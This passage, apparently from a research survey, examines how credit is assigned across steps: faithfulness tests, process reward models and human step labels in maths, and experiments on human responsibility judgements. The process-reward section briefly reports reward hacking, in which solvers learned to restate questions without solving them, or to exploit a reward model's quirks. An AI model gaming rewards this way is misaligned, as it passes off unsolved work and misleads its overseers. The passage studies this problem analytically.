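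In a similar test, described in the supplement to the Deep State Identifier, Liu and colleagues measured the return predictor's accuracy on the whole video, the masked video, and the video with the mask inverted. Half the test runs were successes, so guessing would give 50% accuracy.

| Losses and network | Whole video | Masked | Inverted mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance only, convolutional | 90.1% | 90.1% | 44.6% |
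| Importance and compactness, convolutional | 91.5% | 87.7% | 89.3% |
| All three, convolutional | 90.8% | 89.5% | 64.6% |
| All three, recurrent | 98.7% | 98.4% | 55.6% |

A faithfulness test needs to account for how much a method selects, as F1 does. In the last row, the predictor does well on what the detector kept and little better than chance on the rest, which looks like good evidence of faithfulness. The first row looks just as good, but its detector marks nearly everything, so the masked video is nearly the whole video and the inverted one is nearly blank.

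The second row shows a different problem. That detector's mask values added up to about a seventh of the first row's total, yet the predictor was still right 87.7% of the time. Multiplying a frame by a small number dims it but doesn't remove the information, so high accuracy on the masked video can't show that the predictor relied on the brightest frames. Deleting frames would be a cleaner test, though it would give the predictor videos unlike any it saw in training.

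Plausibility and faithfulness can also conflict. The cube-lifting reward model described earlier learned to reward red instead of size. A faithful explanation of that model would highlight the step where the red cube left the table, even when the larger cube was blue. People marking the same run would choose other steps, and the resulting low score would correctly indicate that the model had learned the wrong thing. Adjusting the explanation to match the human marks would raise the score and hide the error, but the robot would still pick up the red cube.

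## Human step labels and learned step rewards in mathematical reasoning

Annotators who mark the decisive moment of a run have to compare events. In written mathematics, they can answer the narrower question of whether a step is correct, and the answer doesn't depend on who is solving the problem. A process reward model is a network that scores each step of a written solution, whereas an outcome reward model gives the whole solution one score. Developers use step scores to choose among finished solutions, to guide a search while the solver is still writing, or as rewards in training.

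The training targets for these scores usually come from people who judge each step or from Monte Carlo estimation, in which a program restarts the solver from the step many times and records how often it reaches the right final answer. The two often disagree, and more data would not make them agree, because they measure different things.

### Five ways to start a sum

Suppose a language model has to add the whole numbers from 1 to 20 and gets the answer, 210, in 60% of its attempts. These are five possible first steps, with invented success rates:

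| First step | Correct? | Success rate afterwards | Value change |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Pair the ends: 1 + 20, 2 + 19 and so on all make 21" | Yes | 90% | +0.3 |
| "We need 1 + 2 + … + 20" | Yes | 60% | 0 |
| "Add them one at a time" | Yes | 40% | −0.2 |
| "There are 19 numbers to add" | No | 60% | 0 |
| "There are eleven pairs, each making 21" | No | 10% | −0.5 |

Any human would call the miscount of 19 an error, but it doesn't lower the chance of success, because this solver either notices the slip or never uses the number. Restating the problem is correct but doesn't raise the chance of success. Adding the numbers one at a time is a sound plan, but it lowers the chance of success because this solver often slips in long sums. With a more careful solver, the last two columns would change but the second would not.

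Monte Carlo labels come in two forms, soft and hard. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, ran eight completions from each step. The soft label is the share that succeed, and the hard label marks the step correct if at least one succeeds. Under the hard rule, the miscount would pass almost every time. The eleven pairs would pass 57% of the time, because with a 10% success rate the chance of at least one success in eight is 1 − 0.9⁸. On a very hard problem, the rule can also mark a good step wrong. If the solver succeeds from that step only one time in twenty, all eight completions will fail 66% of the time.

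A hard label therefore marks roughly the earliest step after which a particular solver's chance of success stays near zero. When the researchers required more of the eight completions to succeed, the resulting models got worse at both finding errors and choosing solutions.

The two kinds of label can still agree well on easy problems. *Math-Shepherd* (2023), whose procedure the later study followed, reports that hard labels from four completions matched human labels 86% of the time on grade-school problems. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) tries to remove one cause of disagreement by having a language model check whether a successful completion explicitly corrected the step in question. If it did, the completion counts as a failure for that step. This check would catch the miscount whenever the solver noticed it. The change makes sense if the label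 is meant to measure correctness, but the original label was right as an estimate of the chance of success, because this solver does recover.

### What the human labels record

The best-known human step labels are in PRM800K, which Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) collected at OpenAI for *Let's Verify Step by Step*. Labellers marked each step positive, neutral or negative. A neutral step had to be correct, reasonable in context and easy to verify. A positive step also had to make progress towards the solution, and everything else was negative. The labels therefore include a human judgement of progress, but the final scoring ignored that judgement by counting neutral steps as positive. This made little difference to the results. When the reward model picked one of 1,860 solutions to each problem, it chose correctly 78.2% of the time with neutral steps counted as positive and 77.4%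 with them counted as negative.

According to *AutoPRM* (2024), Uesato and colleagues (2022) had annotators mark the first "significant error" in a solution, defined as a step that is incorrect or that puts the correct solution out of reach unless the solver revises it. The same mark could therefore mean that the step was incorrect or that it led to a dead end.

In the main phase of PRM800K, labellers stopped at the first negative step. Lightman and colleagues mostly gave them wrong solutions that the current reward model had rated highly, so errors that fool a reward model are overrepresented in the data. They collected 1,085,590 labels on 101,599 solutions. After removing quality-control labels and those from tasks that a labeller could not complete, they trained on about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions. To join the main phase, a labeller had to agree with the researchers' answers at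 least 75% of the time on 30 test questions. Lightman and colleagues don't report how often two labellers agreed with each other.

*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is the standard test of whether a model can find the first error in a solution. Experts with doctoral-level training read 3,400 model-written solutions and marked the earliest wrong step in each, or recorded that they found no error. Errors include unjustified assumptions and missing conditions as well as false statements. The experts marked only the first error because the steps after it are hard to judge. If a solver has wrongly found x = 2, for example, the algebra that follows may be valid but still not lead to the right answer.

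Three experts read each solution. If they disagreed, a fourth and then a fifth joined until three gave the same answer. The researchers discarded the solution if no three of the five agreed. They discarded about 30% of solutions overall. The agreement figures below cover only the remaining solutions.

| Source of problems | Right-answer solutions with an error | First three experts agreed, solution has an error | First three experts agreed, no error |
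|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade school) | 3.5% | 66.7% | 95.9% |
| MATH (competition) | 18.8% | 59.4% | 91.9% |
| OlympiadBench | 32.2% | 52.8% | 85.0% |
| Omni-MATH (Olympiad) | 51.8% | 47.8% | 80.1% |

With each group weighted by its size, the first three experts agreed on 66% of the retained solutions, and on about 46% when the discarded ones are included. Agreement was this low even for mathematics with reference solutions at hand, which makes the low agreement on agents' logs in the failure-attribution benchmarks less surprising. The experts rarely disagreed about sound solutions, but disagreed much more about where a flawed one first went wrong.

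In *MedPRMBench* (2026), a similar benchmark for medical reasoning, two physicians working independently agreed on 84.7% of 5,763 steps, with a Cohen's kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.69. The calculation uses their first answers, before any second check or filter. But both physicians started from the same machine-made error labels, which may have inflated their agreement, as in TrajErrBench.

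The first column of percentages in the ProcessBench table shows how often solutions with the right final answer contain a step that experts rejected. On Omni-MATH, more than half do. A single success after an error shows only that the error didn't reduce the chance of success to zero, and the error may still have lowered it. Under the hard Monte Carlo rule, though, one success is enough for a step to pass.

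### Which labels teach a model to find errors

Zhenru Zhang and colleagues on Alibaba's Qwen team trained the same 7-billion-parameter network on different kinds of label and tested each version on ProcessBench and best-of-8. In best-of-8, the reward model picks one of eight solutions and scores a point if that solution's final answer is right.

| Training labels | Training samples | ProcessBench F1 | Best-of-8 accuracy |
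|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo, Math-Shepherd data | 440,000 | 28.9 | 64.3 |
| Monte Carlo, new data | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9 |
| Judged by a language model, new data | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3 |
| Human, PRM800K | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9 |

ProcessBench's F1 is the harmonic mean of two accuracies: the share of flawed solutions in which the model finds the exact first error, and the share of sound solutions that it passes. Blind guessing scores lower here than in the earlier F1 examples. For a nine-step solution, about the average length on OlympiadBench, the best blind strategy is to answer "no error" a quarter of the time and otherwise name a step at random. That passes 25% of sound solutions and finds 8% of errors, for an F1 of 12.5. On OlympiadBench the two Monte Carlo models scored 13.7 and 19.4, so the first did little better than blind guessing. The human-labelled model scored 50.7, even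 though PRM800K contains only problems from MATH, which are easier than OlympiadBench's.

The Monte Carlo model trained on the new data passed only 41% of the sound OlympiadBench solutions, as one would expect if its training labels had often marked good steps wrong because the solver couldn't finish. The one trained on Math-Shepherd data passed 94% but found only 7% of first errors. On grade-school problems, the model trained on the new Monte Carlo data scored 74.0, compared with 68.2 for the one trained on human labels.

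The comparison between human and Monte Carlo labels is imperfect because the two sets cover different problems and solutions. PRM800K labellers also followed nearly the same first-error rule as the ProcessBench experts, which gives their labels an advantage on this test. Comparing the model-judged labels with the new Monte Carlo labels is better controlled because both cover the same 860,000 solutions, and there too the Monte Carlo labels gave a lower F1.

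Best-of-8 reverses the order of the last three rows, but the gaps are tiny, and none of the four models beat a majority vote among the eight answers, which scored 66.2%. The researchers argue that best-of-8 rewards models for tolerating bad steps, because a solution with a bad step still counts as a success if its answer is right. ProcessBench contains 521 such solutions. Combined across problem sources, the paper's results show that the model trained on human labels found the error in about 33% of these solutions and the model trained on Math-Shepherd data in about 4%.

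Best-of-8 also put the Monte Carlo models at an unfair disadvantage because it multiplied the step scores. Multiplying is reasonable if each score is the probability that a step is correct, but not if it is the probability of eventual success. Suppose one solution's chances of success after each step are 0.5, 0.8 and 1, and another's are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. The products are 0.40 and 0.50, which favour the second solution, although the first is certain to succeed. Zhenru Zhang and colleagues found that using only the last score worked much better for Monte Carlo models and worse for the others.

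They then kept only the solutions for which Monte Carlo estimation and the language-model judge agreed on the location of the error, about 40% of the total. The disagreement in the other 60% combines sampling noise, mistakes by the judge and differences between a step's correctness and its chance of success, and the experiment can't separate them. Filtering still helped, and the final 7-billion-parameter model, trained on a larger filtered set, scored 73.5 on ProcessBench and 67.6% on best-of-8, the latter above the majority vote.

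### The case for rewarding progress

Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) argue in *Rewarding Progress* that a step reward should measure value change, which they call progress, instead of correctness, because a solver may need to write trivial, repetitive or even wrong steps on the way to an answer. They compute progress for a second solver, the prover, instead of the solver in training. The effective reward in training is $Q^{\pi} + \alpha A^{\mu}$, where $Q^{\pi}$ is the solver's own chance of success after the step, $A^{\mu}$ is the prover's value change and $\alpha$ sets the weight of progress.

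The argument for scoring steps by how much they change the chance of success, rather than by the chance itself, comes from search. A search that can keep only a few partial solutions might have to choose between a step that lowers a high chance of success by 0.05 and one that raises a low chance by 0.20. Ranking by the chance of success can keep the first step and drop the second, even though only the second made progress.

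The need for a separate prover is less obvious. Ordinary training already compares each step's result with the solver's average, so adding the solver's own value changes tells it nothing new. A prover that nearly always fails gives changes close to zero, and so does one that nearly always succeeds. Setlur and colleagues build stronger provers by letting the solver try $K$ times and keeping its best attempt, which succeeds with probability $1-(1-p)^K$ if the selection is perfect. Take two steps that leave the solver with chances of 0.2 and 0.4:

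| Attempts by the prover | After the worse step | After the better step | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.59 | 0.87 | 0.28 |
| 32 | 0.999 | 1.000 | Under 0.001 |

In the search experiments, four attempts worked better than two or thirty-two. A weaker prover can also help a stronger solver. The 27-billion-parameter solver did better with a 9-billion-parameter prover than with one its own size.

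Searching with these rewards was over 8% more accurate than ranking complete solutions with an outcome model, and used between a fifth and two-thirds of the computation. In reinforcement learning, test accuracy was over 7% higher than with outcome rewards alone, and the smaller solver needed about a sixth as much training to reach the same accuracy. Earlier automatic step rewards had produced gains of only one or two per cent in training. These results are good evidence for progress as a training signal, but weaker evidence against human labels, since the main comparisons are with outcome rewards and raw success rates, not with a model trained on human judgements.

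In the same study, solvers rewarded with a strong prover's raw success rate learned to rephrase the question and never solve it. A strong prover can succeed from a restatement, so restating scores highly at every step. A reward based on value change would give it nothing. Because a restatement is true, a correctness label that counts neutral steps as positive would also approve of it, although a final-answer reward would discourage it.

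Using models trained to predict correctness as rewards creates its own problems. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that solvers can learn to exploit a process reward model's quirks without reasoning any better. *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a wrong solution full of fluent steps can receive a large bonus. To prevent this, it centres the bonuses by subtracting the average across wrong solutions to the same problem. If two wrong solutions have average step scores of 0.9 and 0.7, they get +0.1 and −0.1, so the better one still ranks higher but wrong solutions gain nothing as a group.

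Progress also predicts human error labels better than the raw success rate does. In *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (2026), a model trained on progress scored an average F1 of 36.6 on ProcessBench, compared with 27.7 for one trained on plain Monte Carlo success rates. This is probably because a low success rate may only mean that the problem is hard, while a sudden drop points to a specific step. But neither measure detects miscounts that don't lower the success rate.

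### Credit and attribution in a chain of thought

Monte Carlo values are expensive for the long reasoning of recent models. Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026), in *RREDCoT*, spent 100 GPU-hours computing them for 30 exam questions, with up to 40 segments per solution. Their own method adapts the reward redistribution of RUDDER and needs no extra completions. After each segment it computes two probabilities under the solver itself, that of the reference answer ($R$) and that of a reference solution ($v$). The segment's credit is the rise in both:

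$$\sigma_t \propto (R_{t+1} - R_t) + (v_{t+1} - v_t).$$

They distinguish credit from attribution, which traces what led the model to produce its text, whether or not that text earned a reward. A common attribution method deletes a segment and measures how much the model's later output depends on it. If a solver writes "call the total S", every later line may depend on that name, yet choosing it has no effect on the chance of a right answer. The segment would get high attribution but near-zero credit.

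Scores from deleting segments correlated strongly with scores from gradients, another attribution method. The redistributed rewards were closest to the Monte Carlo values, especially towards the end of a solution. An attribution score can therefore describe the model accurately and still give little information about which steps earned the reward. None of these comparisons involved human labels, so they can't show which scores a mathematician would agree with.

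The gains in training were modest. Accuracy was higher than with GRPO, a standard method that spreads the reward evenly, on the 2024 AIME exam (90.8% versus 85.0%) and the 2026 exam (47.5% versus 44.2%), but lower on the 2025 exam (58.3% versus 60.0%). Each exam has 30 questions, so the largest difference is less than two questions. Training took 1.5 to 2 times as much computation as with GRPO.

The method also depends on its reference solution. If a solver takes a different valid route, each good step may make the reference solution less probable and so lose credit. A reference solution can also bias human labellers towards one path. Lightman and colleagues withheld reference solutions for this reason, while Zheng and colleagues supplied them because experts hesitated without them.

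### Harder problems and stricter rules

Human step labels remain the usual standard for evaluation, even for methods that don't train on them. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) trains its model without step labels, then tests it on ProcessBench. *GPRM* (November 2026) still uses ProcessBench, along with PRMBench, which labels every step. According to the survey *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), PRMBench has a language model insert errors into correct solutions and people check the result. *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (2026) uses symbolic checks to create training solutions with a known first error. Inserting errors avoids disputes over where they occur, but the inserted errors may not resemble the ones that solvers make.

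*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses natural errors from much stronger solvers. Mathematicians spent over 500 hours labelling 1,860 steps in 200 solutions to recent Olympiad-level problems. A Qwen process reward model with 72 billion parameters scored 78.3 at finding the first error on ProcessBench but only 37.3 on Hard2Verify, where GPT-5 scored 69.7. Weaker models tended to pass nearly every step. The Qwen model's drop reflects both harder problems and a stricter standard, under which a step fails if it relies on a result that the solver hasn't properly justified.

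When labelling every step, Pandit and colleagues also reject any step that builds on an earlier mistake. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) formalizes a similar rule by labelling the solution so far instead of the single step. Once that label turns to "wrong", it stays wrong. The chance of success can recover, so this rule and value change give different results whenever a solver corrects itself. If the solver in the sum writes "there are 19 numbers" and then "no, 20", the rule labels the solution so far as wrong even though its chance of success is still 60%.

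Labels for full proofs have begun to record how serious an error is. In *QEDBENCH* (2026), 48 experts marked the location of errors in university-level proofs and graded each proof on a six-point scale, where a proof with a fundamental logical failure scores 0.25 and one with a lapse in exposition scores 0.9. Annotators for *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) continue past minor defects and record every relevant problem up to the first fatal one. They would presumably note the miscount and continue until the eleven pairs. These labels come closer to separating errors by their effect on the outcome, although the experts judge the written argument, not what a particular solver would do next.

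*Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) gives a verifier no credit for pointing to the right passage for the wrong reason, whereas ProcessBench would count that as correct. The paper's benchmark uses referees' reports on AI attempts at research-level problems and contains 24 errors across 16 proofs. The researchers left out one of the four AI systems because its proofs contained so many errors.

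## How people assign responsibility across a sequence of events

Marking the decisive step in an agent's run is a judgement of responsibility, like those people make about sports teams and accidents. In mathematics, by contrast, an annotator can reject a step without considering its consequences. Psychologists have studied judgements of responsibility in short games where anyone can calculate the chance of winning at each point, so people's answers can be compared with value change.

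### The second coin

In 1990, Miller and Gunasegaram described to people a game in which two players toss a coin each, one after the other, and win a prize if the coins match. When the coins didn't match, 92% thought the first player was more likely to blame the second than the other way round (Gerstenberg, Lagnado and colleagues, *Rational Order Effects in Responsibility Attributions*). Yet both tosses were pivotal, since a different result from either player would have won the prize, and neither player controlled the coin.

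Spellman (1997), in *Crediting Causality*, proposed that people judge how much each event in a sequence changed the probability of the outcome, given what had already happened, and assign responsibility in proportion to those changes. When two players each toss a coin and the outcome is a match, the chance of a match is one half before anyone tosses and still one half after the first toss. The second toss takes it to 0 or 1, so the second player gets all the responsibility. These changes in probability are equivalent to value changes, so if people really judge this way, the states they mark as critical are a fair test of a model that estimates value changes.

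The account also covers sequences in which people favour the first event. When each event causes the next, as in a string of mishaps that makes someone late, the first mishap may already make lateness likely, and the later ones add little to that likelihood. Spellman found the predicted pattern for both kinds of sequence in four experiments with students.

In one experiment, Allen and Barry perform tasks in turn on a game show, and their team wins if Barry succeeds. If Allen does well, Barry gets an easy task, at which he succeeds 90% of the time. If Allen does badly, Barry gets a hard task, at which he succeeds 10% of the time. Suppose Allen does well half the time, so the team starts with a 0.5 chance of winning. A good performance by Allen raises that chance by 0.4, to 0.9, and Barry's success adds only 0.1, so Allen gets most of the credit for the win. If Allen does badly and Barry still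 succeeds, the changes are −0.4 and +0.9. People's ratings followed these changes closely, with one exception that Gerstenberg and colleagues noticed in the published results. In versions where Barry was equally good at both tasks, Allen's performance had no effect on the team's chances, but people still gave him more credit for a win when he had done well.

### When the result is already settled

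*When contributions make a difference* (Gerstenberg and Lagnado, 2012) reports two experiments on cases like this. In the first, 41 people judged 32 teams in an invented Olympic sport. Each team's three athletes performed in turn, knowing the earlier scores, and each received between 0 and 10 points. A team needed 15 points to qualify, so if the first two athletes scored 4 or less between them, the team could not qualify even if the third scored 10. Participants rated the team's chances after each score, then rated each athlete's blame or credit from 0 to 10.

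The clearest comparison uses teams whose athletes all had the same score. In a team that scored 4, 4 and 4, the result was open until the end, and the last athlete got about as much blame as the others. A team that scored 2, 2 and 2 was already out before the last athlete performed, and in such cases she got about 2 points less blame than the average of her teammates. Credit for wins showed the same pattern. The last athlete got 2.8 points less credit than her teammates if the team had already qualified before her turn, and 0.7 points less if it had not.

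So far this agrees with value change, but value change also predicts that in a hopeless team the last athlete's score makes no difference. It did make a difference. Participants blamed her more for a low score than for a high one, although they understood that the team was out. (Across both experiments, they put the chances of hopeless teams at 4.7 out of 100 on average before the last athlete performed.)

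The second experiment, with 78 people, differed only in that the athletes did not know each other's scores. In teams with equal scores, the last athlete now got as much blame in hopeless cases as in open ones. The team's chances were the same as before, so value change can't explain why the discount disappeared. Gerstenberg and Lagnado suggest that an athlete who knows the team is out has an excuse for not trying, and that people also blame someone for a poor performance because it would have mattered in other circumstances.

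An agent that has crossed the bridge without the key can no longer succeed, like a team that can no longer win. If it then blunders about in front of the locked door, its value stays at 0. But because the agent doesn't know the door is locked, a viewer who judges it as these participants judged athletes would still hold the blundering against it. Under TraceElephant's rule, annotators label the earliest step at which failure became inevitable and disregard everything after it. These participants disregarded later actions only in part, and only for athletes who knew the result.

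### Ten guesses and four errors

In the coin game, the last event is also the only one that changes the chance of winning, so the experiment can't separate the two explanations. Parker, Paul and Reinholtz (2016), in *Perceived Momentum Influences Responsibility Judgments*, used a game in which several events matter. They told 188 people about a team of ten players who each guessed which of two colours a computer had picked at random. The players guessed in turn and in secret, so no guess could influence another. The team lost if more than three players were wrong, and exactly four were. Participants saw the results in one of two orders and said which of the four wrong players was most to blame, or that all four were equally to blame, or that nobody was.

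In one order, six correct guesses came first and the four errors came last. In the other, three errors came first, then six correct guesses, then the fourth error. Each error was pivotal in both orders, because the team would have won with one fewer error.

After six correct guesses, the team loses only if all four remaining players are wrong, which happens one time in 16, so its chance of winning is 0.9375. In the other order, the chance falls from 0.172 at the start to 0.008 after three errors, because all seven remaining players have to be right. It then doubles with each correct guess, reaching 0.5 before the last player guesses.

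| Error | Errors last: chance before and after | Drop | Three errors first: chance before and after | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.9375 → 0.875 | 0.0625 | 0.172 → 0.090 | 0.082 |
| Second | 0.875 → 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.090 → 0.035 | 0.055 |
| Third | 0.75 → 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.035 → 0.008 | 0.027 |
| Last | 0.5 → 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 → 0 | 0.5 |

Participants answered as follows:

| Most to blame | Errors last | Three errors first |
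|---|---|---|
| Player who made the first error | 25% | 1% |
| Player who made the last error | 44% | 66% |

Value change explains the most common answer. In both orders, the last error causes the largest drop in value, and more people blamed it than any other error. A test of pivotality would have rated all four errors equally.

It does not explain the effect of order. The last error causes a drop of 0.5 in either order, but 50% more people blamed it when it followed six correct guesses. Spellman's account, which assigns responsibility by relative contribution, partly explains this. The last error makes up 53% of the total drop across the four errors when they all come last and 75% when three come first, so it should attract more blame in the second case. But the account fails for the first error, which almost nobody blamed when three errors came first, even though its absolute drop is larger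 in that order and its share rises from 7% to 12%.

A second experiment, in which 199 participants judged a team that won because exactly four players guessed correctly, showed the same pattern for credit. The last correct guess got the most credit from 68% of participants when all four correct guesses came together at the end, and from 84% when it was separate from the other three. The first correct guess got the most credit from 16% and 0%, respectively.

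These results also suggest that annotators can disagree widely even when the log is short and they miss no mistakes, simply because people differ about what makes an event responsible. The participants had a ten-line table, knew all the rules and had nothing to overlook. Yet the percentages for the errors-last order imply that two participants picked at random would have given the same answer only 28% to 35% of the time.

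### Expecting a streak to continue

Parker and colleagues think the order matters because people expect streaks to continue, even when the events are independent. They call this perceived momentum. An error after six correct guesses is surprising because it breaks a streak, and people hold surprising events more responsible. The first error breaks the streak when the errors come last, and the last error breaks it when three errors come first.

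They looked for evidence of this in three further experiments. In one, 294 people rated the team's momentum after every guess before they assigned blame. Of those who blamed a single player, 60% chose the player after whose guess their momentum rating had fallen the most. But rating momentum may have encouraged people to think in terms of streaks. When the errors came last, 38% blamed the first error, compared with 25% in the original experiment. People may also have used the momentum scale to say how well the team was doing, which would make the ratings partly estimates of the chance of winning.

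Another experiment, with 195 people, avoids both problems. Half of the participants read that an unexpected delay had held up the game just before the last guess. A delay can't alter the chance that a guess about a random colour is right. Without it, 47% blamed the last player when the errors came last and 76% when three came first. With the delay, the figures were 60% and 48%, a difference small enough to be chance. (The paper prints a p-value below 0.08 for it, but the reported chi-square of 1.44 corresponds to about 0.23.)

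In the last experiment, 169 people saw eight of the ten results and had to say which of the two hidden guesses, the fourth or the tenth, was wrong. Both were equally likely to be wrong. When the tenth guess followed a streak of errors, 57% chose it, compared with 40% when it followed a streak of correct guesses. People therefore expected streaks to continue, but only fairly weakly.

A mistaken belief about streaks could rescue value change as a description of what people do, provided that the values are the ones people believe in. Suppose a viewer thinks that each guess has a 70% chance of having the same result as the one before it, and that the first guess is an even bet. The drops in the viewer's estimate of the team's chances are then quite different:

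| Error | Drop, errors last | Drop, three errors first |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.24 | 0.12 |
| Second | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| Third | 0.21 | 0.05 |
| Last | 0.30 | 0.70 |

The first error now causes a larger drop when the errors come last, and the last error causes a larger drop when it stands alone. The last error still causes the largest drop in both orders. These results match the answers. A belief of 60% gives smaller differences in the same directions. If the delay makes people treat the last guess as an even bet again, its drop is 0.5 in both orders, which also fits the delay experiment.

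The calculation doesn't prove that people reason this way, and surprise might affect blame differently. But if they do, the credit assigned by a learned model with perfectly accurate values would differ from human marks wherever people misjudge the chances, and the evaluation would wrongly penalize the model for those differences.

### Importance beforehand and pivotality afterwards

The run in which the agent leaves the key behind and then falls off the bridge has no pivotal step. Lagnado, Gerstenberg and Zultan (2013), in *Causal Responsibility and Counterfactuals*, start from a graded measure that deals with such cases. An event's responsibility is

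$$\frac{1}{1+N},$$

where $N$ is the smallest number of other things that would have to change to make the event pivotal. If a candidate wins a committee vote by 6 to 5, every supporter's vote is pivotal and has a responsibility of 1. If the vote is 11 to 0, five other votes would have to change first, and each has a responsibility of 1/6. In the run with two fatal mistakes, only the other mistake has to change, so each gets 1/2. Value change gives the first mistake everything.

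People's intuitions about such runs may follow neither rule. Gerstenberg and Lagnado recount Mandel's (2003) finding that when a man takes a fatal dose of poison but dies in a car crash before it can work, people name the crash as the cause of death. The fall from the bridge resembles the crash, since it ended the run before the missing key could matter. However, *Counterfactual thinking and recency effects in causal judgment* (2021) reports that people's usual preference for later events reverses when more than one event was enough to produce the outcome (overdetermination). Whether an annotator blames the fall or the missing key may depend on whether she pictures the agent arriving at the locked door.

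Lagnado and colleagues argue that people consider both pivotality, graded or not, and criticality, which is how important a person's contribution seemed before anyone acted. They tested this by having 40 people judge a player, A, in team games with different rules. In some games the team could win only if A succeeded, and in others a teammate's success could replace A's. People rated A's criticality as high in the first kind of game and lower in the second, and the rating fell further as more teammates could replace A.

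Criticality and pivotality both affected the later ratings of responsibility. In two games where A was equally far from being pivotal, the average rating was 66 out of 100 when A's success had been necessary and 25 when it had not. In games where A was equally critical, the average was 48 when two other results would have had to change for A to be pivotal, and at least 82 when A was pivotal. A formula combining both factors correlated at 0.90 with people's ratings, compared with 0.77 for graded pivotality alone and 0.67 for criticality alone. *Making a positive difference* (Gerstenberg, Lagnado and Zultan, 2023) also links judgements of criticality closely to responsibility.

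Criticality corresponds roughly to state importance, since neither depends on what anyone went on to do, and pivotality corresponds roughly to counterfactual dependence. An annotator who marks the bridge as critical could mean that crossing it always matters, that this particular crossing settled the run, or, if people combine the two, some of each. Her mark alone doesn't indicate how much of each she meant. For a comparison with state importance, it would be safer to ask annotators before they see what the agent did next.

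Engl (2022), in *A Theory of Causal Responsibility Attribution*, gives the example of two people who each fire a gun and hit a bystander, though one was far more likely to hit. Both shots were pivotal, but the more dangerous one seems worse. His measure therefore averages how pivotal an event turned out to be with how pivotal one would have expected it to be when the person acted. He tested it on four invented scenarios, some with people acting in turn, and each time the ratings differed in the direction he predicted. Lagnado and colleagues had studied only players who acted independently and left sequences for later research.

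### Broken rules

Suppose a company's computer sends an empty email to a non-existent address whenever two people are logged in at the same time, and nobody knows this. Alice and Zoe both log in, and the email goes out. Philosophers gave about 2,000 people versions of this story and asked most of them who had caused the email. When the two women logged in at the same moment, 81.5% answered "both". When one logged in half an hour after the other, 44% named the later one alone and 40% named both, so timing affected people's answers even though both logins were necessary.

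The researchers then added a company policy that only Alice may log in during the morning, so that someone stays free to answer the telephone. The policy has nothing to do with the email, yet when both women logged in at nine o'clock, 80% of people now said that Zoe alone had caused it. The policy also largely outweighed the order in which they logged in. Without the policy, 48% named Alice when she logged in after Zoe. With it, 15% named Alice and 63% named Zoe.

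None of the formal definitions of credit distinguishes the two logins in this way, because breaking the policy didn't make Zoe's login any more likely to produce the email. The experiment doesn't show whether people blamed Zoe for misbehaving and then adjusted their view of the cause, or saw the forbidden login as unusual and therefore as a more likely cause. Either way, if an agent ignores an instruction to write its notes in French, and a correctly formatted but mistaken search then ruins the run, an annotator may give the language of the notes more weight than it deserves.

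Some labelling rules could strengthen this tendency. TrajErrBench requires a critical error to contradict something citable. This makes labels easier to defend, but it also directs annotators' attention to breaches, even when a poor choice that no rule forbids may have done more damage.

When nobody had broken a rule and the computer deleted important customer emails, 43% said that neither woman had caused the deletion, up from 11% for the harmless email. People seem reluctant to name a cause for harm that nobody could have foreseen. The Who&When guideline doesn't allow "neither" as an answer.

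### The wording of the question and knowledge of the outcome

People can also point to one person when asked what could have changed an outcome and another when asked who will be blamed for it. In an experiment at Trinity College Dublin, two players each picked a card and would have won if exactly one of them had picked red. Both picked black. Asked to complete a sentence about how the players could have won, 40% of participants changed only the first player's card and 24% changed only the second's. But 62% of the same participants expected the first player to blame the second more, and 10% expected the reverse. When a second experiment described the same winning conditions in terms of black cards, more people changed the second player's card (38%) than the first's (25%), but the answers about blame hardly changed.

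Annotators of failed runs face both counterfactual questions and questions about responsibility. In Who&When, the formal definition is counterfactual, but annotators are instructed to identify who was directly responsible. The Dublin results suggest that people may judge responsibility without having worked out the counterfactual, and that the description of success in the task instructions could influence which alternative comes to mind.

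Hindsight bias is the tendency to see an outcome as more predictable than it was after learning what happened. Annotators of failed runs nearly always know that the run failed, and often why. Suppose the agent takes the key and then falls off the bridge. Its chance of success before the fall was 0.8, but a viewer who has seen the fall may feel that the crossing was always risky and remember the chance as 0.5. If she judges by value change, the fall is now a drop of 0.5 instead of 0.8, and an earlier event may look worse by comparison. But she may also blame the crossing more because she feels the agent should have seen the danger. Hindsight bias could therefore move her mark in either direction.

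Outcome bias is a related tendency to judge a decision by its result instead of by what was known when it was made. In Engl's example, a reckless driver who hits nobody made the same decision as one who hits a pedestrian. Annotators who see only failed runs don't see cases where the same decision turned out well.

Traverse tells its annotators not to use hindsight, but they still know the ending. The method in Gerstenberg and Lagnado's first task is better because participants rated the team's chances after each score, before seeing the next one. Annotators could similarly read a log with the ending hidden and estimate the chance of success as they go. They would miss errors that only become apparent later, so a second reading with the ending visible would still be useful.

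### From short games to agent logs

None of these experiments asked people to read an agent's log, and some of the findings are more likely to carry over to that task than others. The effect of broken rules seems likely to carry over, because annotators are looking for things the agent did wrong and the task instructions give them rules to check. Researchers could test this by adding an irrelevant rule, which one harmless step happens to break, to the instructions shown with half the copies of a log, and checking whether more annotators mark that step when they see the rule.

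The preference for the last event probably carries over only partly to agents' runs. Errors in the guessing game were independent, but in an agent's run one mistake often leads to the next, and people tend to favour the first event in such chains. Annotators for several benchmarks also have to mark the earliest mistake of some kind, which should shift their marks toward earlier steps. People seem most likely to favour the last event in runs with independent mistakes, especially if the last one produces a visible failure such as a crash or a rejected payment.

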